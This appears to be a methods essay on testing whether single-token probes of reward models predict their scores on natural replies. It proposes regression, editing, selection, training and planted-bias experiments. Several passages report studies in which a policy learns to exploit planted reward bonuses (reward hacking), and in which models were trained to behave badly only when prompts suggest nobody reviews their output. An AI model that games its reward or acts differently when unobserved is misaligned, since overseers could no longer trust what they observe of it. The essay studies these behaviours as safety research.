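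Another of their measures suggests why the templates missed some of the bias. In the first version, a harmless template with the word "black" got a higher toxicity score than a harmless template from the rest of the set about 76% of the time. But the templates were so plainly harmless or toxic that this bias almost never pushed a harmless sentence above a toxic one. Real comments are less clear-cut, so a shift of the same size probably causes more mistakes. Likewise, a reward model's small bonus should cause more mistakes when a policy's replies are close in quality.

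The later version of Perspective was better for most groups on real comments under 100 characters, but it had improved much less across comments of all lengths. The correction had concentrated on short comments, where the training data was most imbalanced and the bias had been worst. The templates are also short, so their large improvement was a fair guide to short comments but too optimistic about longer ones.

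This case is better evidence for scores on edited or templated replies than for single-token scores, such as the low ones that some reward models give to the bare names of identity groups. The probes were complete sentences that looked like things people post, and the training data contained many short comments with the same terms. Preference data seem to contain few one-word replies. Raters had also labelled each comment individually, so training fixed the level of the toxicity scores, which preference training does not do for rewards.

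### Neurons, gratings and natural scenes

For decades, neuroscientists studied the visual cortex by showing animals bars, spots and gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini et al., 2005) reviews the resulting models. The models accurately describe responses to simple patterns, but several experiments had found that responses to natural scenes could differ markedly from their predictions.

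In one of those experiments, David, Vinje and Gallant (2004) mapped neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys using both moving gratings and sequences of natural images. With either kind of stimulus, a narrow range of orientations and stripe widths excited each neuron. The patterns that inhibited a neuron were more diffuse and depended on the kind of stimulus. Gratings could therefore show reasonably well what excites a neuron but mislead researchers about what inhibits it.

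Prediction in the other direction, from natural inputs to synthetic ones, has worked well for some properties. Carandini et al. describe a study in cats in which Touryan and colleagues built models of neurons from responses to natural images and used them to predict responses to gratings. The predicted preferred orientation differed from the measured one by 3.6 degrees, and the predicted tuning width by 6.3 degrees on average. Predicting the response to a whole complex image was much harder, and for most cells the accuracy was far below the ceiling set by the neurons' own variability.

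In related work on cats, natural images and random patterns gave similar maps of what each neuron responds to, but the natural images drove the neurons more strongly. Relying on random patterns alone would therefore have given the wrong response strength. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* found that, in marmoset retinas, models fitted to random noise predicted responses to natural movies less accurately than models fitted to the movies did. Models fitted to the movies likewise predicted responses to noise less accurately than models fitted to noise.

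Part of this failure doesn't apply to reward models. Neurons adapt to what they have recently seen, so a cell may process a natural movie differently from noise, whereas a reward model's weights stay the same from one input to the next. But parts of the input interact in both cases. Inhibition is hard to detect unless something else in the image is exciting the neuron. Similarly, the effect of "not" on a reward score can't appear unless the reply contains something to negate.

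### Images that maximise a unit

Researchers can inspect an artificial vision network by generating an image that activates part of it as strongly as possible. Christian and colleagues compare the strings they found by search to such images and call both "superstimuli", meaning inputs that provoke an unusually strong response. They argue that the strings can help show which features a reward model responds to.

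*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well synthetic images help people predict what activates a feature detector in a network trained to classify photographs. Participants saw reference images for one detector, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with natural photographs that also activated the detector strongly. They also answered faster and with more confidence when the references were natural.

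Participants who saw a single reference image were still more accurate with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (65%). Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing detectors known for being easy to interpret made no significant difference.

Synthetic extremes were clearly informative, but the simpler method was better. For a reward model, the equivalent of that method is to collect many ordinary replies and read the ones with the highest and lowest scores. The case for strings found by search is probably weaker than that for synthetic images, because the image method includes constraints that make its results look more natural, whereas Christian and colleagues' search optimised only the reward.

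Even the 82% is close to a best case, because Borowski and colleagues wanted participants to do as well as possible. Each pair contained one photograph that activated the detector very strongly and one from the opposite extreme. Best-of-n selection often involves choosing between replies whose scores are much closer together. An image or string that shows what produces the maximum may not help much in predicting which of two middling inputs will score higher.

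## What experiments would show that a probe generalises?

Testing a probe's predictive validity requires two measurements of the same reward models, the probe's results and a separate record of how those models behave on natural responses. Psychologists call the second measurement the criterion. They developed methods for comparing a test with a criterion long before language models existed, and researchers have recently applied them to AI evaluation. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), for example, treats predictive validity as one kind of evidence that an AI evaluation measures what it is supposed to measure.

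To state the standards formally, let $x_k$ be the probe's result for case $k$, which may be a word, an attribute or a whole reward model, and let $y_k$ be the criterion for the same case. A probe can meet any of these standards:

- *Direction:* $x_k$ and $y_k$ have the same sign more often than someone would get right by always guessing the commoner sign.
- *Ranking:* Kendall's tau between the two sets of results is above zero by more than chance would explain.
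- *Size:* on new cases, a fitted line $a + b x_k$ comes closer to $y_k$ than a constant guess does.
- *Added value:* on new cases, the probe reduces the error that remains after using cheaper predictors, such as length.

Psychologists call added value incremental validity. If $z$ stands for the cheaper predictors and MSE for the average squared error on new cases, the gain from the probe is

$$\Delta = \text{MSE}(y \mid z) - \text{MSE}(y \mid z, x).$$

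A claim that a probe predicts something needs a test of prediction, because the pattern of correlations can suggest a different answer. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve AI benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. In a factor analysis, the four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, which suggested that they measure nothing distinct. Yet three factors predicted a held-out work benchmark slightly better than one general index did.

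Two tests can also agree only because they share a format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. For example, accuracy on one social bias benchmark ranked the models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Similarly, a token test and a sentence test that both use a question about the greatest thing ever might agree only because they share that question. The criterion for judging a probe should therefore come from ordinary prompts.

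### Fixing the claim in advance

A testable claim that single-token scores generalise must specify the attribute, the prompts, the policy and the kind of prediction. For example, Christian and colleagues' results on agency and communion suggest that if one reward model ranks agency words higher than another does, it will also give relatively higher scores to replies that advise independence over closeness to others. The prompts would be 500 real requests for personal advice, and the policy would be Tulu 3 8B SFT, which would write 64 replies to each. The prediction would be directional, with a minimum effect of 0.1 standard deviations of the scores for replies to the same prompt.

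The researcher should also write down the word list, the statistical model and the threshold for success before scoring anything. Zhu did most of this. One of Zhu's hypotheses required that adjusting for release date would lower the main factor's share of the variance by at least 15 percentage points. The drop was 14.9 points, and Zhu reported a failure. Without a threshold set in advance, a drop of that size could easily have been counted as a success. However, the plan didn't specify which type of statistical model to use for the prediction test. Using several factors gave better predictions than using one with linear models, but worse predictions with tree-based models.

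### Predicting scores within a prompt

The experiment that needs the least compute involves no training. The reward model scores all 32,000 replies, and the researcher computes a summary $T_{ij}$ of single-token scores for reply $j$ to prompt $i$. A simple summary is the average score of the reply's content words, each scored alone as a response to the same prompt. If the 64 replies to a prompt contain about 2,000 different tokens, scoring them for every prompt takes a million very short runs, about as many as eight exhaustive token searches on a Llama vocabulary.

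The regression is

$$r_{ij} - \bar r_i = \beta_T (T_{ij} - \bar T_i) + \beta_L (L_{ij} - \bar L_i) + \beta_F (F_{ij} - \bar F_i) + \beta_P (P_{ij} - \bar P_i) + e_{ij}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $L$ is the log of the reply's length, $F$ is the average log frequency of its words, $P$ is the reply's log probability under the base model, and $e$ is the error. A bar marks the average over all replies to the prompt. *One Bias After Another* divides log probability by the number of bytes in the reply, which allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers.

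Subtracting each prompt's averages removes the arbitrary constant in its scores. It also keeps differences between topics from affecting the regression, as they could if replies on a cheerful topic happen to score well. *One Bias After Another* points out that a correction can work on figures pooled over many prompts and still fail in best-of-n, which compares replies to one prompt.

The researcher fits the regression on half of the prompts and tests it on the other half, with and without $T$. Suppose the other predictors explain 12% of the variance on the test prompts, and adding $T$ raises this to 15%. With 16,000 test replies, that gain would be statistically significant. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the regression would put only slightly more reply pairs in the right order, about 63% instead of 61%. The threshold should therefore specify a minimum gain as well as statistical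 significance.

As a control, the researcher shuffles the single-token scores among words of similar frequency, recomputes $T$, and repeats this 1,000 times. The real scores should predict better than at least 950 of the shuffled sets. If they don't, the individual words' scores add little to the prediction.

Controlling for base-model probability is harder to justify. Christian and colleagues traced the agency and communion difference to the base models' probabilities, so including $P$ may remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Reporting the results with and without $P$ would be best. If $T$ predicts rewards only when $P$ is left out, the token scores contain information about natural replies, but the base model might supply the same information without any probe.

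A variation of the experiment can test claims about how two reward models differ. The researcher puts the two models' scores on a common scale, then uses the difference between their values of $T$ to predict the difference between their rewards for the same reply. Good replies tend to score well with both models, so the subtraction removes much of the effect of quality. Christian and colleagues have published the reward models they trained from Llama and Gemma on identical data, so this version requires no new training.

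None of the studies described so far ran either regression. *One Bias After Another* came closest when it fitted a correction for length on 293 prompts and checked it on 512 others. The same split would work for token scores.

### A length ladder

If the regression fails, a length ladder can show where the prediction went wrong, which the regression itself won't. The ladder can do this because it tests the same word or value in longer and longer responses to one prompt. The prompt in the table is "What should I look for in a new job?"

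| Step | Agency version | Communion version |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "Freedom" | "Friendship" |
| Phrase | "Freedom to set your own hours" | "Friendship with your colleagues" |
| Sentence | "Look for a job that gives you freedom to set your own hours." | "Look for a job that gives you friendship with your colleagues." |
| Constructed reply | A 200-word reply with the agency sentence as its main advice | The same reply with the communion sentence instead |
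| Sampled reply | A policy's own reply that mainly recommends independence | A policy's own reply that mainly recommends good relationships |

One pair of words would prove little, so a test might use 40 pairs, with ten prompts and several wordings at each step from single words to phrases, sentences and constructed replies. At each step, the researcher averages the score gap for each pair, ranks the 40 gaps, and compares the ranking with the one for single words. Suppose the rank correlation (tau) is 0.7 for phrases, 0.6 for sentences and 0.1 for constructed replies. The word scores would then predict the ranking for sentences, but would barely predict the ranking for replies, where other text surrounds the sentence.

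One sentence should matter less in a 200-word reply than it does alone, so a shrinking gap is not in itself a failure. But small gaps are also noisier, and noise lowers tau. Comparing two sets of wordings at the same step shows how much of the drop in tau is due to noise.

The last two steps help show why a probe fails. If the ranking holds for constructed replies but not for sampled ones, the cause is probably another feature that tends to appear with the value in the policy's writing, such as longer or more specific advice.

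Christian and colleagues have tested parts of the ladder, as has Yang, but both studies changed the question along with the length. Attributes such as the number of items in a list can't be tested at the first step, and Ravuru and Srivastava note that searches over short sequences of words miss them too.

### Editing natural replies

Next, the researcher adds an attribute to real replies that lack it and removes it from replies that have it, using RATE's double rewrite to cancel the rewriter's other changes. The researcher does this for 20 attributes with widely different single-token scores, which predict whether adding each attribute should raise or lower the reward. If both directions are equally common, guessing would get 15 or more of the 20 right only about 2% of the time.

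The wording of the rewriting instruction determines what the experiment measures. Bharadwaj and colleagues made answers vaguer by asking GPT-4o to touch on more aspects of the subject in less detail. They then made the vague answers specific again by asking it to go deeper into the most relevant aspect. The two answers in each pair therefore differ in breadth as well as vagueness, and a reward model might favour the vague one for its breadth. Using several differently worded instructions for each attribute would show whether the result depends on the wording.

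Reber and colleagues check the rewriter by rewriting a reply twice, which should restore its original attribute and leave its score about the same. When they did this with sentiment edits of ordinary assistant replies, the scores shifted. If the shift is much larger than the estimated effect of the attribute, that effect could come from a small part of the shift that failed to cancel.

The attributes for this experiment could also come from explanations of a reward model's preferences instead of word lists. For example, He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 pairs of replies that a reward model had scored, kept those that passed their editing tests, and grouped them into six possible biases. Comparing token scores with a list like this would show how many of a reward model's preferences also appear in its scores for single words.

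### Measuring selection

The editing experiment measures how much an attribute changes the score, but users see only the reply they get. The researcher therefore compares how often the attribute appears in the policy's samples with how often it appears in the replies that best-of-n selects.

Suppose half of the responses have an attribute that adds 0.2 standard deviations to the reward, and scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. In best-of-2, both samples have the attribute a quarter of the time, so the selected reply has it too. A quarter of the time neither has it. In the remaining half, exactly one does. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the reply with the attribute wins with probability $\Phi(0.2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.556$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attribute's frequency among selected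 replies is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.556 = 0.528.$$

Best-of-2 therefore raises the attribute's frequency from 50% to about 52.8%. More generally, if a share $p$ of responses have the attribute and it adds $\delta$ standard deviations to the score, the frequency after selection is $p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$. Under the same assumptions, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations raises the frequency to about 59% in best-of-16 and 64% in best-of-256.

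A researcher needs about 2,500 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 52.8% at the usual 5% significance level. Counting only the pairs in which exactly one reply has the attribute roughly halves that number. The win rate to detect is then 55.6% instead of 52.8%, which takes about 620 such pairs, or 1,240 prompts. A study with 100 prompts would probably miss an effect of this size, so finding no effect of selection would be very weak evidence that there is none.

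*BiasReducer* (2026) used a good design for this experiment. The original reward model and its corrected versions chose from the same fixed sets of 16, 64 or 256 replies, so any difference in their choices came from the reward models. The paper used one set of prompts to choose the corrections and a separate set to test them. It measured how many of the chosen replies were unnecessarily wordy, and the same procedure would work for replies that recommend independence.

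The researcher can also put the effect from the editing experiment into the formula to predict the attribute's frequency, then compare that prediction with the observed frequency. If the frequency rises much more than predicted, the attribute probably occurs alongside something else that raises the reward model's score, as in Hahm and colleagues' keyword experiments.

A researcher could run a token search on the 113 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for best-of-16 selection, then label the attributes of the replies that those models selected. A large collection of reward models is the hardest part to assemble, and it already exists.

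### Short training runs

A training experiment needs reward models that differ on the probe and are otherwise as similar as possible. Reward models built from Llama and Gemma differ in many ways besides their token rankings, and Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch between the base models of the reward model and the policy can spoil training. One solution is to train a Llama policy and a Gemma policy with each reward model. If the probe's prediction is right, then in both families the policy trained with the agency-leaning reward model should recommend independence more often than the policy trained with the other.

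A cleaner experiment would change the probe's result directly. The researcher briefly trains two copies of one reward model on pairs of one-word answers, with agency words preferred in one copy and communion words in the other, then uses each copy to train a policy. If the token rankings diverge but the policies behave alike, single-token scores can change without affecting how the reward model shapes a policy. If the policies also diverge, the reward model's scores for one-word answers and full replies depend on something in common.

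The length of the runs matters. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on its scores. The judge was a language model and not a reward model, but it also turned each reply into a number for training. The total reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b,$$

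where $b$ is 1 if the reply has the planted feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing and self-praise. Wang and colleagues tested each on two datasets.

In two of the eight runs, the policy never exploited the bonus. In the other six, exploitation became visible at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. A run of 100 steps would have revealed only two of the eight biases. A short run can therefore show that a reward model teaches a preference, but it can't rule one out.

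Wang and colleagues also found a useful way to decide how long to train. They measured how strongly each feature correlated with good answers during the first 60 steps. On both datasets, the policy exploited a feature sooner when this correlation was stronger. Once exploitation began, every feature spread quickly except the rewarded format. The policy produced that format in only 66% of trials when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features, which may explain the slower spread. The share of high-scoring replies using the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, so an accurate estimate of the bias's size would not have predicted how fast this feature spread.

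Each condition also needs several random seeds. Suppose policies trained with two different reward models differ by 6 points in how often they recommend independence, and repeated runs with the same reward model have a standard deviation of 4 points. With one run each, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points, so the result could easily be chance. With five runs each, it falls to 2.5 points, and the difference is just significant at the usual threshold.

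### Planting biases of known size

The experiments so far compare two measurements, neither of which is known to be correct. If a researcher plants a bias in a reward model, its presence is known in advance, so the researcher can check whether the probe detects it.

Researchers who audit language models already use this design. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it used only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it also had the best tool. Some tools that revealed useful evidence when tested alone did not help the agent in its investigations.

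Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but its gains were much smaller on models that had learned it from example conversations. A test of reward model probes should therefore plant biases in more than one way.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to behave badly only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses, and five matching controls that always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack brought out the bad behaviour at about the same rate in both groups, so without the controls, the attacks could have appeared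 to detect the hidden behaviour. Briefly training 5% of the weights on examples of the behaviour did separate the groups, because the models with the hidden behaviour learned it faster.

For reward models, a researcher could plant biases by changing which reply is marked as preferred in some training pairs. A reasonable design has 80 small reward models, 20 with no planted bias and 20 at each of three bias sizes, about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. Because planting can fail, the researcher then measures the size of each bias on edited natural replies. Kane and colleagues set criteria in advance for whether a hidden behaviour was clear enough, and used only the seven AuditBench models that met them. Whoever runs the probe should not know which reward models have a bias.

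Some of the planted biases should affect only full replies, to show what a token probe misses. Others should affect only one-word answers, to show how often the probe flags a bias that has no effect on natural responses, which is the main worry about single-token scores.

Even a fairly accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when real biases are rare. Suppose a probe finds 80% of real biases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless attributes. If 50 of 1,000 attributes are truly biased, it flags 40 biased attributes and 95 harmless ones, so only 30% of its alarms are correct. Exhaustive token search makes this worse, since a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,280 harmless tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000. Testing the probe on 20 unbiased reward models gives only a rough estimate of its false-alarm rate. If it flags none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

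### How many reward models are enough?

Christian and colleagues' ten reward models came from two families, and models in the same family tend to resemble each other. A standard formula estimates how many independent observations such a sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of reward models, $m$ is the number in each family, and $\rho$ is the correlation between members of a family. For two families of five and a correlation of 0.5, the ten models are worth about 3.3 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, they are worth 2.4. Adding more Llama-based and Gemma-based models would hardly help, nor would adding more versions of the same prompt.

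Desai and colleagues allow for this problem by resampling whole families when they calculate the uncertainty of their correlations. Their 53 models come from 31 families. The method fails with only two families, because half of the random resamples contain the same family twice, so they can't be used to compare families.

Even with ten fully independent reward models, a correlation between probe results and natural behaviour would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. A study needs about 29 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a true correlation of 0.3. There may not be that many unrelated base models of suitable quality. Claims about words or attributes within a single reward model are easier to test because a researcher can add more words and prompts, but the results apply only to that model.

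Unreliable measurements make a real relationship look weaker. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between what the probe and the criterion would show without measurement noise, the expected observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y},$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that is not noise, and the correlation between two equivalent versions of the measurement estimates it. For a token probe, the two versions could be separate lists of agency words. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7, the probe's reliability is 0.6 and the criterion's is 0.5. The observed correlation will then be only about 0.38.

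Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but a developer choosing a reward model with a noisy probe should not rely on the corrected figure, because the probe's predictions correlate at 0.38, not 0.7. The corrected figure shows how much a longer word list or more prompts might improve those predictions.

Random seeds are part of this noise. Christian and colleagues fixed their seeds so that others could reproduce their training runs, but this doesn't show how much the token rankings would change with a different seed. Yang cites a limited budget as the reason for not repeating every experiment across seeds. Training with three or more seeds for each base model would let a researcher check whether the difference between two families is larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe.

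People who haven't seen the rewards should check whether a sample of replies has the attribute, since a language model that labels thousands of replies may make systematic mistakes. People can also judge whether the attribute makes the reply better. This second judgement is needed to decide whether the reward model's behaviour is a fault, but not to show that a probe predicts that behaviour.

### Success, partial success and failure

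The thresholds below are examples, and a study of a particular use might need stricter ones. They apply to results on new prompts, with the controls in place.

| Experiment | Success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt regression | Token scores explain at least 2 more points of variance | They do so only without base-model probability | The gain is reliably below 2 points |
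| Length ladder | Tau of at least 0.3 between single words and sampled replies | The ranking holds only for phrases, sentences or constructed replies | The ranking is lost at the first phrase |
| Edited replies | Correct direction for at least 15 of 20 attributes, and roughly correct sizes | Correct directions but wrong sizes | Directions no better than guessing |
| Selection | The attribute's frequency changes by about the predicted amount | It changes in the predicted direction only | It doesn't change, or changes the other way |
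| Training | Policies differ as predicted across seeds and base models | They differ as predicted for some base models only | They don't differ, although a planted bias does change them |
| Planted biases | The probe finds 80% of biases of 0.2 standard deviations, with at most 5% false alarms | It finds only large biases | It flags biased and unbiased models equally often |

To conclude that a probe fails, the researcher has to show that any remaining effect is too small to matter. A non-significant result isn't enough, because the study may have been too small. *One Bias After Another* used this reasoning for a different question, whether its corrections damaged reward models. It tested whether the loss in accuracy was reliably smaller than 5 percentage points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The within-prompt regression can use a margin of 2 points of variance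 in the same way. If the uncertainty range includes both 0 and 4 points, the result is inconclusive and the researcher needs more data.

The right experiment also depends on how the probe will be used. A developer who only selects among samples can rely on a probe that passes the selection test, even if nobody has tested it in training. The training runs are needed to show that a reward model's token preferences shape the assistants trained with it, because the policy's initial behaviour also affects what it learns.
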